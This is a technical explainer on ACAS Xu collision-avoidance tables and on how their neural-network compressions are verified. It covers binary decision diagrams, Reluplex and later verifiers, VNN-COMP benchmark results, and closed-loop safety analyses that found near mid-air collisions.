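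The tables have grown since 2018, and those in the published standard total 5 GB, about twice the size of the prototype tables and over 40 times the 120 MB target. The standards committees published them in that form, so they evidently accepted that manufacturers could build equipment to hold them.

Compression researchers still consider storage a problem. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021) describes a 4 GB table as challenging because few memory products of that size meet avionics requirements. In 2026 Boniol and colleagues called the size of the tables a serious obstacle to using them on drones. These are general assessments by people proposing a solution, and they do not establish a limit for current certified hardware.

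The 120 MB figure described older equipment that the developers hoped to reuse, so it is a poor guide to the memory available on a computer designed for ACAS Xu. For new equipment, the choice depends on whether the extra memory would cost more to certify than a neural network. Compression could still be useful with more memory because, according to the 2018 paper, a network could then represent a larger and more detailed table, perhaps one closer to the several hundred gigabytes that dynamic programming first produced.

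#### An exact alternative

Boniol and colleagues propose compressing the table into a *binary decision diagram*, which preserves every advisory. The diagram is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, like a decision tree, but identical branches are stored only once. The method suits ACAS Xu because large regions of the table have the same advisory.

The researchers first number each variable's grid values in a binary code where consecutive numbers differ by only one digit, so neighbouring states have similar descriptions and share more of the diagram. The order in which the diagram tests the binary digits also affects its size. For the table that applies after a strong right turn, a first attempt needed 902,180 nodes, and software that searches for a better order reduced this to 483,638. If each node takes 12 bytes, the diagram occupies about 6 MB. Five diagrams of that size would need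 about 30 MB, well under the old target.

The improved order puts the questions about τ last. Boniol and colleagues interpret this as a sign that τ has relatively little influence on the advisory, and they suggest that dividing the networks by τ may therefore have been a poor choice.

The diagrams reproduce the table's best advisory in each state exactly, but they don't store the scores. Suppose the tracking software assigns equal probability to two states. In one, COC scores 0.1 more than a turn, and in the other, the turn scores 10 more than COC. Averaging the scores favours the turn, but a diagram would return COC for the first state and the turn for the second, with no basis for choosing between them. The system also needs scores to apply online costs and to handle encounters with several intruders. A network can support all these uses because it keeps approximate scores, while a diagram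 gives exact advisories for a single intruder in a known state.

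## What can be proved about a single network's output?

The simulations of the 45-network array could not rule out a bad advisory in situations they didn't include, and testing a single network has the same limit. Păsăreanu and colleagues ran an ACAS Xu network on every combination of the grid values and checked the advisories, but in flight the five inputs can also fall between those values. Testing a thousand values of each input would mean 10¹⁵ combinations, which would take almost 32 years for one network at a million combinations per second. Inputs between the tested values would still be unchecked.

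The gaps matter because a tiny change in the inputs can change the advisory. A network's scores vary continuously, but the system chooses the advisory with the best score, so the choice can switch where two scores are almost equal. Unless the onboard software rounds every input to a grid, only a mathematical proof can cover all the inputs in a region.

### Statements about a whole region

An *open-loop property* states that for every input in a given region, the network's output satisfies a given condition. It is called "open-loop" because it covers only one evaluation of the network, not what happens next, when the aircraft moves and the network receives new inputs. Whether the aircraft avoid each other is a separate, closed-loop question.

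Păsăreanu and colleagues proved many small properties of this kind. They grouped grid inputs that had the same advisory into clusters, drew a region around each cluster, and checked whether the network gave that advisory throughout. In one region, the five inputs, rescaled to similar ranges, differ from a central point by at most 0.28 in total, and the network always advises clear of conflict (COC). They proved that the network gives no wrong advisory in 125 regions. In another 52, they could rule out only particular wrong advisories. They also found inputs for which the network advised a strong right turn instead of COC.

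### A proof with two ReLUs

A *verifier* is a program that either proves such a property or finds a counterexample, an input that violates it. A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how it works:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

Because a ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, y is the size of x without its sign. Its true maximum is 1.

The quickest way to bound y is to track the range of each quantity separately. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because the two terms reach 1 at different values of x, 1 and −1.

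Splitting on the sign of x removes the impossible combination. If x is at least 0, the second term is zero and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first term is zero and y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.

### Why 300 units are hard

Each ReLU is either active or inactive. Once a verifier fixes the state of every ReLU, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can check it quickly. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of states.

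Most of these patterns are impossible, such as the one where both ReLUs in the small example have positive inputs. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a network with two inputs and 20 hidden units. The units have over a million patterns, but only 91 occur in the square that the network was trained on. The difficulty is discarding the impossible patterns without checking each one.

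No known method can quickly verify properties of every network's output. In their 2017 paper on Reluplex, Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by showing how to turn any instance of a standard logic puzzle into a question about a ReLU network. They also tested Reluplex and existing solvers on two of the ACAS Xu networks, using eight simple problems about whether a score could reach a given value. Within four hours per problem, the logic solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, in at most 93 seconds each.

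### How Reluplex works

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for checking whether a set of linear equations and limits can all hold together. Simplex starts with values that satisfy the equations but may break some limits, then adjusts the variables until every limit holds or it shows that no adjustment will work.

A ReLU is not linear, so Reluplex represents it by two variables, its value before and after the ReLU step, and lets them disagree for a while. It then repeats these steps:

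1. Adjust any variable that is outside its limits, as simplex does.
2. Find a ReLU whose two values disagree and change one of them to match the other.
3. If the same ReLU has needed five such repairs, split the problem into one case where it is active and one where it is inactive.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the two-unit network above. They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. All the variables start at 0, so y is too small, and Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The two ReLU outputs must add up to y, so Reluplex raises the first output to 0.5. The input of that ReLU is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, which makes x = 0.5. The input of the second ReLU becomes −0.5, which agrees with its output of 0. Every condition now holds, so the search ends without a split.

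A verifier proves a property by searching for a violation and showing that none exists. To check whether y can reach 1.5, for example, Reluplex would repeatedly try to repair the ReLUs without success, then split a ReLU into its two cases and find a contradiction in both.

Reluplex also narrows the limits on each variable during the search. If it can show that the input of a ReLU is always positive, that ReLU is active and needs no split. On the ACAS Xu networks, after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, Reluplex often didn't need to split on the rest. When a contradiction follows from an early split, Reluplex can undo all the later splits at once. In the main experiments, the deepest chain of splits averaged no more than 69 for any property, compared with 300 ReLUs in each network.

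### The ten ACAS Xu properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the public ACAS Xu networks. In these networks the lowest score is the best, so "the score for COC is not the lowest" means that the network does not select COC. "The score for COC is not the highest" means only that the network does not rank COC last.

| Property | What should hold | Networks | Reluplex result | Hours |
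|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: COC scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 |
| 2 | Same situation: COC is not the last choice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23.0 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not COC | 42 | All proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Slower intruder straight ahead, flying the same way: not COC | 42 | All proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
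| 6 | Intruder far enough away: COC | 1 | Proved | 50.1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: COC or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11.1 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 27.7 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: COC | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The hours are totals over all the networks that Reluplex finished. Together they come to just over ten days.

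Each property is a set of limits on the inputs and a condition on the scores. Some are defined below, with distances in feet, angles in radians (positive to the left) and speeds in feet per second.

| Property | Inputs | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | Score for COC ≤ 1,500 |
| 3 | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | COC does not have the lowest score |
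| 5 | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400; 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400 | Strong right has the lowest score |
| 7 | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; any θ and ψ; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | Neither strong turn has the lowest score |
| 8 | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; both speeds from 600 to 1,200 | COC or weak left has the lowest score |

To check Property 3, for example, the verifier looks for an input within those limits where the COC score is no higher than any of the other four.

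#### What the violations mean

A network can violate a property because the property misstates what the network should do. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues later judged the behaviour acceptable. All 36 handle encounters in which an advisory is already active, and they strongly favour repeating it, even when the intruder is far away.

The violation of Property 8 was a real error. The counterexample is the input mentioned earlier, for which a network contradicted the table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, so the proof method confirmed a known problem and supplied an exact input that reproduces it.

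#### What the proofs mean

A proved property can also matter less than its wording suggests. In Property 3, two aircraft at most 1,800 ft apart approach each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 ft per second, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a turn at 3 degrees a second would move the ownship only about 20 ft sideways. The proof shows that the network does not classify the situation as safe, but if the aircraft were at the same altitude, no advisory could prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC) at that point. Property 4 leaves more time, between three and nine seconds.

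### Small changes to the inputs

Katz and colleagues also tested *local robustness*, meaning that the advisory stays the same for all inputs within a given distance of a chosen point. They tested five points on one network at several distances, measured as the largest change to any one input value. At the first point, no change of up to 0.025 altered the advisory, but Reluplex found a change of at most 0.05 that did. At the fifth, no change of up to 0.1 altered it.

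The time for the fifth point rose steeply with the size of the region, because more ReLUs can change state in a larger one:

| Largest change to any input | Time to prove robustness |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 s |
| 0.025 | 221 s |
| 0.05 | 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | 14,560 s |

The small-drone networks of Irfan and colleagues are not always locally robust either. This alone is no reason to reject a network, because any system that advises a turn for only some inputs must switch somewhere, and inputs close to the switch cannot be robust. Robustness is useful evidence where designers know the advisory should be uniform, which is why Păsăreanu and colleagues looked for clusters first.

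### How later verifiers cut the time

Most later progress came from better bounds, which settle more ReLUs without a split.

#### Symbolic intervals and straight-line bounds

Plain ranges lose the connection between quantities that depend on the same input. Take ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1) for x between −1 and 1. The first term ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2, so subtracting the ranges gives −1 to 3. But neither ReLU's input is ever negative here, so the difference is (x + 2) − (x + 1), which is always 1. *Symbolic intervals* keep such expressions in terms of the inputs for as long as possible. ReluVal, a verifier from 2018, uses them and splits the input region into smaller boxes when the bounds are too loose.

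When a ReLU could be in either state, a verifier can enclose it between straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives y ≤ 1, because x cancels. This proves the exact bound for the two-unit network without splitting. Neurify, a successor to ReluVal, uses such straight-line bounds and splits on individual ReLUs where the bounds are too loose.

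The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the lines to make the bounds as tight as possible. For any slopes a and b from 0 to 1, ReLU(x) is at least ax and ReLU(−x) is at least −bx. Adding these bounds gives y ≥ (a − b)x. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 shows only that y is at least −1, while equal slopes give the exact minimum of 0. The program adjusts the slopes much as training adjusts a network's weights. If the bounds still fail to prove the property, it splits on a ReLU and uses each case's condition to compute new bounds. These calculations suit graphics processors, which can work on many cases at once.

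#### Star sets

NNV and nnenum track the whole region through the network instead of bounding each score. They represent the region as a *star set*, which consists of a centre, a few directions, and linear limits on how far a point may lie along each direction.

In the two-unit example, the region starts as a line segment from −1 to 1. The ReLUs split it into two segments, one where only the first unit's output is positive and one where only the second's is. The verifier adds the outputs along each segment and finds that y ranges from 0 to 1. Splitting wherever a ReLU can change state makes the result exact, and NNV can then construct the full set of inputs that violate a property instead of a single counterexample. The number of sets can grow quickly, so both programs try coarser, faster approximations first.

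#### Marabou

Marabou is a successor to Reluplex from the same group. It combines the simplex-based search with reasoning about the network's structure and can divide a problem among several processors. Its developers checked Properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, whereas the original tests left some out. Together with the six single-network properties, these make up the 186 checks that researchers now use to compare verifiers.

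### ACAS Xu in the verification competitions

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers run every entry on rented computers of equal cost, and whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each of its checks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 13 programs and 30 benchmarks.

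The 2026 limit for each of the 186 ACAS Xu checks was 116 seconds. Three programs completed them all, and they agreed that 139 properties hold and 47 do not. These are some of the results:

| Program | Main method | Reported as holding | Violations found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | Straight-line bounds with splitting | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| PyRAT | Sets described by linear expressions, with splitting | 139 | 47 | 186 |
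| Vibecheck | Combination of bounds, star sets and splitting | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 139 | 44 | 183 |
| NNV | Star sets | 130 | 47 | 177 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and optimisation | 115 | 42 | 157 |
| SuperSimple | Counterexample search, then bounds without splitting | 54 | 38 | 92 |

In a rough comparison based on the competition's time limits, each of the three leading programs was at least 1,500 times faster than Reluplex on property 6, which took Reluplex 50 hours. The 186 limits add up to just under six hours, while Reluplex took more than ten days for the 166 checks it completed. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since the leading programs used a computer with 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor.

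The results also settle the five checks on which Reluplex timed out and 15 that were not in the original tests. If all of Reluplex's answers were right, the property holds in nine of these 20 checks and fails in 11. Six of the new checks apply Properties 3 and 4 to networks that Katz and colleagues had left out, which cover cases where no advisory is active and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute. COC may well be the right advisory in those cases, so a violation would not be a fault.

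A member of the organising team wrote SuperSimple partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. Without any splitting, it proved 54 of ACAS Xu's 139 true properties and found 38 of the 47 violations. The remaining cases need splitting, so the benchmark is not trivial, but it no longer separates the best programs from one another.

Programs in the competition can earn points for correct answers they have not proved. SobolBox samples a network, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its author describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a program gains on average from reporting an unproved property as true if it is right more than about 94% of the time. On ACAS Xu, all 115 of SobolBox's reports that a property holds were consistent with the other programs'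 results, but a certification authority could not accept them as proofs.

### Rounding errors and software bugs

A proof about a network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but most verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result. Reluplex may need millions of steps to check one property, so rounding errors can build up. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded one millionth. They say this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee them.

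A small tolerance can change the answer for the two-unit network. The property y ≤ 1 holds for x between −1 and 1, but with no margin. If the rules allow a counterexample to exceed the input limits by 0.0001, then x = 1.0001 gives y = 1.0001, which counts as a violation. One program could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both would be correct under the rules.

VNN-COMP used to allow such a tolerance. Since 2026, a counterexample has to satisfy the input limits exactly. A program still gets points for a counterexample whose output misses its condition by up to 0.0001, but that counterexample does not count against another program that reports a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference calculation also rounds, so a borderline case may still depend on the software.

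The avionics computer would also round, perhaps differently from the verifier, and the ten properties leave no margin for rounding errors. Proving a stronger property would help. For example, if the score for COC is always at least 0.01 above the lowest score, rounding errors much smaller than that cannot make COC the advisory.

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. On the 2026 ACAS Xu checks, the organisers counted one of nnenum's answers as wrong, and three from another program, ACT. A new program, Agate, produced invalid counterexamples because of a last-minute bug, and received 46 penalties. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI programming assistant Claude Code, matched the best programs on ACAS Xu. A wrong counterexample is easy to detect by running the network on it, but a wrong proof may go unnoticed unless another program finds a violation.

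One remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof in a form that a simpler program can check. Katz and colleagues suggested this in 2017, and the VNN-COMP organisers describe it as a long-term goal.

### How good a test is ACAS Xu?

The benchmark is useful because its networks are public, are small enough for any research group to use, and come from a serious attempt to build a safety system. The inputs have physical meanings, so an engineer can judge whether a counterexample matters. This is harder for image networks, where a property typically concerns tiny changes to thousands of pixels. The benchmark includes both true and false properties. Its networks have not changed, so results from 2017 and 2026 address the same problems.

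Proving properties of an ACAS Xu network's output is unusually easy because the network has only five inputs. Halving the range of every input splits the input space into 32 boxes, compared with 2³⁰⁷² for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs. Having few inputs also limits the number of possible ReLU patterns. The 50 units in the first layer can each be on or off, which gives about 10¹⁵ combinations, but at most 2.4 million of these can occur, because 50 flat boundaries can't divide a five-dimensional space into more regions than that.

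Success on ACAS Xu is weak evidence that a verifier can handle larger networks. In the 2026 competition, the verifier nnenum completed 98% of the ACAS Xu checks but finished 11th of 13 overall, though it entered only about half of the benchmarks. The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights and constants, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

Developers have also had years to adjust their programs to the same 45 networks. The competition lets them choose settings for each benchmark. In 2025, they had to do so before the organisers released the final tests, but this does little to prevent tuning when the tests are already public. NNV's developers say that they tailor its approach to each benchmark, while NeuralSAT, which completed 183 of the ACAS Xu checks, uses no tuning. The organisers hope to reduce tuning in future competitions. One existing benchmark makes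 tuning less effective by using rewritten versions of ACAS Xu and other networks, which compute the same outputs but have more ReLUs that could be in either state.

For aviation, the choice of properties is a bigger weakness than the size of the networks. Researchers wrote the properties in 2017, more than three years before RTCA published the ACAS Xu standard, and they do not cover the whole range of encounters. If the limits in Property 7 define the full input range, Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of it by volume. Volume is a crude measure, since most of the range consists of harmless encounters. Some properties also cover unrealistic encounters. Properties 1 and 2 apply only when the ownship flies faster than 678 knots, above the speed of sound.

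None of the ten properties requires the network to agree with the table throughout the input range, or to leave enough time to avoid an NMAC. The properties also apply to the network's raw scores, but the system adds online costs to those scores before it chooses an advisory. Suppose that a network scores COC at 5.2 and a weak left turn at 5.0, which satisfies a property that forbids COC. An online cost of 0.3 on the weak left turn would raise its score to 5.3, and the system would choose COC if the other turns also scored above 5.2. A proof about the final advisory would have to include those costs.

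The 2026 competition added two more ACAS Xu benchmarks, "monotonic" and "isomorphic", with 50 checks each. They use a new file format that lets a single property refer to several evaluations of a network, or to several networks. The organisers had not yet published descriptions, but the names suggest that the first tests whether scores move in a consistent direction as an input changes, and that the second compares networks with each other. Six of the 13 programs scored in the part of the competition that included these benchmarks, and alpha-beta-CROWN came first.

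## Do the networks prevent collisions when used second after second?

An encounter can end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) even if every advisory satisfies an open-loop property. For example, if the intruder is straight ahead and the property forbids clear of conflict (COC), a network that alternates each second between a strong left turn and a strong right turn satisfies the property every time. After 30 seconds, an ownship flying at 200 ft per second would be only about 160 ft to the side of its original path, compared with 3,820 ft if it had held a steady strong turn.

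Conversely, a bad advisory may do no harm if the next one corrects it. *Closed-loop safety* means that no NMAC occurs over a whole encounter, as the network's advisories affect the aircraft's motion and that motion affects later advisories.

The 45-network array makes this claim harder to prove because the system switches between networks as the previous advisory and the time to loss of vertical separation (τ) change. If the network for "weak right" advises a strong right turn, a different network chooses the next advisory one second later. A proof about either network alone does not cover the switch between them.

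### How the aircraft move between advisories

Most closed-loop studies of turns treat each aircraft as a point that flies at constant speed and starts to turn instantly. If the ownship has speed v, heading φ and turn rate u, its position (x, y) changes as follows:

dx/dt = v cos φ, dy/dt = v sin φ, dφ/dt = u

An advisory fixes u for one second at 0, 1.5 or 3 degrees a second, to the left or right. If the ownship starts at the origin and flies along the x-axis, its position after t seconds of turning is:

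x = (v/u) sin(ut), y = (v/u)(1 − cos(ut))

Here u is in radians per second. At 200 ft per second, a strong turn moves the ownship 5 ft sideways in the first second but 512 ft in ten seconds. Both distances halve at 100 ft per second.

A simulation of the closed loop repeats these steps every second:

1. Compute the distance ρ, the bearing θ and the relative heading ψ from the positions and headings of the two aircraft.
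2. Run the network for the previous advisory and the current τ.
3. Turn the ownship at the advised rate for one second and move the intruder along its path.

*Reachability analysis* covers whole sets of states, rather than one encounter per run. A forward analysis starts with every state in which an encounter can begin and computes every state that could follow a second later. It repeats this until the set contains an NMAC or stops changing. A backward analysis starts with the NMACs and computes the states that could have come one second before. It discards those in which the network would have given a different advisory, and repeats. If it reaches a state in which an encounter can begin, it has found a path to an NMAC.

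Forward analyses usually overestimate the range of positions the aircraft can reach. Suppose a program divides distance into cells 100 ft wide, and the aircraft are moving apart at 30 ft a second. If they start in the cell between 500 and 600 ft, one second later they are between 530 and 630 ft apart, which overlaps two cells. The program has to keep both cells, so it calculates that the aircraft might stay between 500 and 600 ft apart forever. If such an analysis finds no NMAC, the system is safe under the assumptions made, but any NMAC it finds may be a result of the overestimate.

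### Conditions that make one advisory safe

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues looked for a condition on a single output that would guarantee safety from then on, so that they would not have to follow encounters over time. They trained nine networks, one for each previous advisory, on the table of VerticalCAS, the open-source system inspired by ACAS Xa, and tested the approach on them.

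The condition builds on the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues derived for the ACAS X tables. An advisory is *safeable* if the ownship can follow it for one second and still avoid an NMAC by strengthening or reversing it afterwards. If an encounter begins in a state with a safeable advisory, and the network always gives a safeable advisory when one exists, no NMAC can occur.

The boundaries of these regions are partly curved, because an aircraft that accelerates upwards at a constant rate a from a climb rate v gains vt + at²/2 in height in t seconds. Reluplex accepts only straight-line conditions, so the team replaced the curves with line segments that could only enlarge the region treated as unsafe. They also assumed that two aircraft that come within 500 ft horizontally might stay that close indefinitely.

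Reluplex ran 42,032 checks in 11 hours and found counterexamples in 3,957 of them, or about 9%. In roughly two-thirds of the counterexamples, the network advised "clear of conflict" (COC). Some counterexamples were clearly dangerous, such as a COC advisory when the intruder was close in altitude and only seconds away.

Other counterexamples arose because the condition is too strict. In some places, the region where a climb is unsafe meets the region where a descent is unsafe at a single point, and the network would have to switch between the two advisories at exactly that point, which no approximation can be expected to do. Julian and colleagues therefore proposed checking only states in which at least two advisories are safeable. The counterexamples show that the guarantee fails, but a counterexample does not necessarily lead to an NMAC.

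### Proofs for two simplified systems

In their 2019 paper, Julian and Kochenderfer followed the encounters with a forward analysis. They divided the inputs into cells and used the verifier ReluVal to find every advisory a network could give within each cell. They assumed that any of these advisories could occur anywhere in the cell, then marked every cell the aircraft could enter in the next second.

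#### VerticalCAS

The VerticalCAS analysis covered only intruders in level flight, so it used new networks trained without the intruder's vertical rate as an input. It used 653,600 cells, and ReluVal needed about 5.5 processor-hours. The analysis proved that the aircraft would be at least 390 ft apart vertically when they lost horizontal separation. The set of reachable states stopped changing 29 seconds later, so the proof also covers an intruder that stays directly above or below.

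The proof needs narrower limits on the ownship's acceleration than the model behind the table. Dynamic programming can accept an NMAC that is very unlikely, whereas a proof has to rule it out. Under COC, for example, the table's model allows accelerations of up to 10.7 ft per second squared in either direction, and the proof at first allowed only 3. Julian and Kochenderfer then widened the limits for all advisories until the proof failed:

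| Extra acceleration allowed either way (ft/s²) | Smallest vertical separation when horizontal separation is lost | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | Yes |
| 2 | 215 ft | Yes |
| 4 | 113 ft | Yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | Yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | No |

The proof also failed when the pilot could respond up to three seconds late. Suppose the intruder is slightly above and the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. The ownship passes above the intruder, so the network reverses its advisory to a climb. By then the pilot may have started to descend, which can lead to another reversal. Julian and Kochenderfer added an online cost that prevents a second reversal, which let them prove safety despite the delay.

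#### HorizontalCAS

HorizontalCAS is an open-source system modelled on early versions of ACAS Xu. It has the same five advisories, but the speeds are fixed at 200 ft per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder. Its 40 networks have half as many units per layer as the public ACAS Xu networks. Julian and Kochenderfer trained them on x and y coordinates instead of distance and bearing because this reduced the overestimation.

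The analysis was still much larger than for VerticalCAS, with 74.1 million cells and 227 processor-hours of ReluVal queries. It proved that the aircraft would stay at least 1,046 ft apart once they had lost vertical separation. The proof assumed that the intruder flew straight and the ownship turned at exactly the expected rate, which for a strong turn was 3.5 degrees a second instead of the usual 3.

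The proof failed if the turn rates varied even slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then recomputed the table with a smaller penalty for alerting and trained new networks on it. The new networks alerted more often, and the proof held for them even if each aircraft's turn rate varied by 0.2 degrees a second.

Two other attempts failed. When the aircraft had equal speeds, overestimation in the calculation let the intruder come closer than it really could. When the position could be wrong by 5% of the distance, many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, so in the calculation the ownship could alternate between them until an NMAC occurred. To fix the second problem, Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalizing reversals more heavily or limiting them.

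Designers can therefore prove closed-loop safety for small networks if they are free to change the networks and restrict the motion. The 45-network array is harder to analyse because its networks are larger and it covers a wide range of speeds.

### Limited scenarios with the ACAS Xu networks

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) analysed the ACAS Xu networks themselves. It assumed that the aircraft were at the same altitude, so only five of the 45 networks were involved, and fixed the speeds at 700 ft per second for the ownship and 600 for the intruder. The intruder flew straight and first appeared 8,000 ft away. Unlike Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis, this one also covered the moments between whole seconds.

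The researchers divided the possible starting positions and headings into 198,764 small sets and followed each one forward in time. If the analysis could not prove a set safe, they split it into eight smaller sets and tried again, up to twice. After about 12 days of computing, they had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states. The share was only about 75% when the intruder approached from ahead on the left or right.

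The method cannot distinguish a real NMAC from overestimation, so the remaining 9.7% is not a failure rate. An NMAC may also be unavoidable in some of those encounters. In an exact head-on encounter under these assumptions, the ownship flies straight for the first second while the computer works out an advisory. Even if it turns strongly from then on, the two aircraft come within about 490 ft of each other.

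*Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, examined ten encounters in which both aircraft flew at the same altitude and would collide if neither turned. The intruder approached from a different direction in each, including a tail chase and a head-on encounter. The ownship received an advisory every two seconds. The researchers analyzed the encounters with two star-set programs, NNV and nnenum. In the results from both, the ownship avoided a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in all ten encounters.

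These results cover small ranges around ten chosen encounters. With nnenum, the ownship's starting position could vary by up to 5,000 ft in one direction and 200 ft in the other, but the speeds and headings were fixed. With NNV, the position could vary by only 100 ft. In nine of the encounters, the two aircraft flew in roughly the same direction, since flight rules usually put opposing traffic at different altitudes.

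### A search backwards from every NMAC

Two members of that team then tried to cover every speed and direction. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the 45-network array safe under assumptions that favoured it:

- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The ownship flies at constant speed and follows each advisory instantly and exactly. Under COC it flies straight.
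- The sensors make no errors.
- The aircraft start more than 60,760 ft apart, just outside the range that the networks cover.

The analysis covered ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 ft per second and intruder speeds up to 1,200 ft per second. Either the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, or τ decreased by one each second. The analysis counted an NMAC when the aircraft were within 500 ft horizontally after losing vertical separation.

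#### Rounding the state

Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network, without changing its weights. All states in the same grid box then receive the same advisory, so one run of the network is enough to find it. The method therefore needs no verifier and works for a network of any size or type.

They rounded positions instead of the distance and bearing to make the backward step exact. For a known turn rate, the positions and velocities one second earlier are a linear function of the present ones. After a strong turn, for example, the program rotates the ownship's velocity back by 3 degrees and moves both aircraft back along their paths. A region with flat sides keeps them under this step, so the program can compute the earlier region without the overestimation of a forward analysis.

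The search works as follows:

1. Divide all possible NMACs into small sets, each with a known last advisory.
2. Calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under that advisory.
3. Run the relevant networks on every grid box in that region and keep only the boxes where they give the required advisory.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no boxes remain, or until one lies more than 60,760 ft from the intruder.
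5. If a path leads back that far, replay it from the start with the original, unrounded networks.
6. If the replay ends safely, make the grid finer and search again.

Bak and Tran prove that this process can end only by showing that the rounded system is safe or by finding an NMAC in the original system. A safety proof for the rounded system does not extend to the original one, but an NMAC found in a replay is a real failure of the original networks.

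The first attempt used a grid with a spacing of 500 ft for position, 100 ft per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. This gave 4 sets of positions, 11 of ownship speeds, 12 of intruder speeds and 240 of headings. With five possible last advisories and two vertical cases, there were 1,267,200 combinations. The search usually found a counterexample in less than a minute, and the original networks also failed in the replay.

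#### Four encounters that end in an NMAC

Bak and Tran describe four of the failures in detail. Their published starting positions and speeds also make it possible to calculate what would have happened if neither aircraft had turned:

| Encounter | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Separation if neither turns | Separation with the networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn at maximum range | 140 | 1,113 | 493 ft | 309 ft |
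| Turn back into the path | 114 | 1,100 | 4,257 ft | 254 ft |
| Fast ownship | 964 | 1,198 | 56,100 ft | 498.5 ft |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | 75 ft | Under 500 ft |

In the fast-ownship encounter, the aircraft lose vertical separation only after 75 seconds, so the table gives their horizontal separation at that moment. In the other encounters, they are at the same altitude throughout.

In one encounter, the intruder approaches from ahead on the left. As soon as it comes within 60,760 ft, the maximum range, the network advises a weak right turn, and the ownship keeps turning right until the NMAC. Bak and Tran cite the ownship's low speed and suggest retraining the networks for a longer range or adding a "do not turn" advisory. The advisory looks more promising, because the aircraft would have passed about 575 ft apart if the ownship had turned right for one second and then flown straight.

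In one encounter that Bak and Tran call "particularly concerning", the intruder comes from behind at almost ten times the ownship's speed. The ownship has already crossed the intruder's path and is moving away from it. When the intruder is about 54,500 ft away, the network advises a weak right turn. Over the next 54 seconds, the ownship turns right through almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path.

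**Fast ownship.** If neither aircraft turned, they would pass each other after about 39 seconds, safely separated in altitude. By the time they lost that separation, they would be more than nine nautical miles apart. The networks instead turn the ownship right by about 115 degrees, and it ends up flying alongside the intruder. Bak and Tran think the ownship could have avoided the NMAC by not turning right in the last few seconds.

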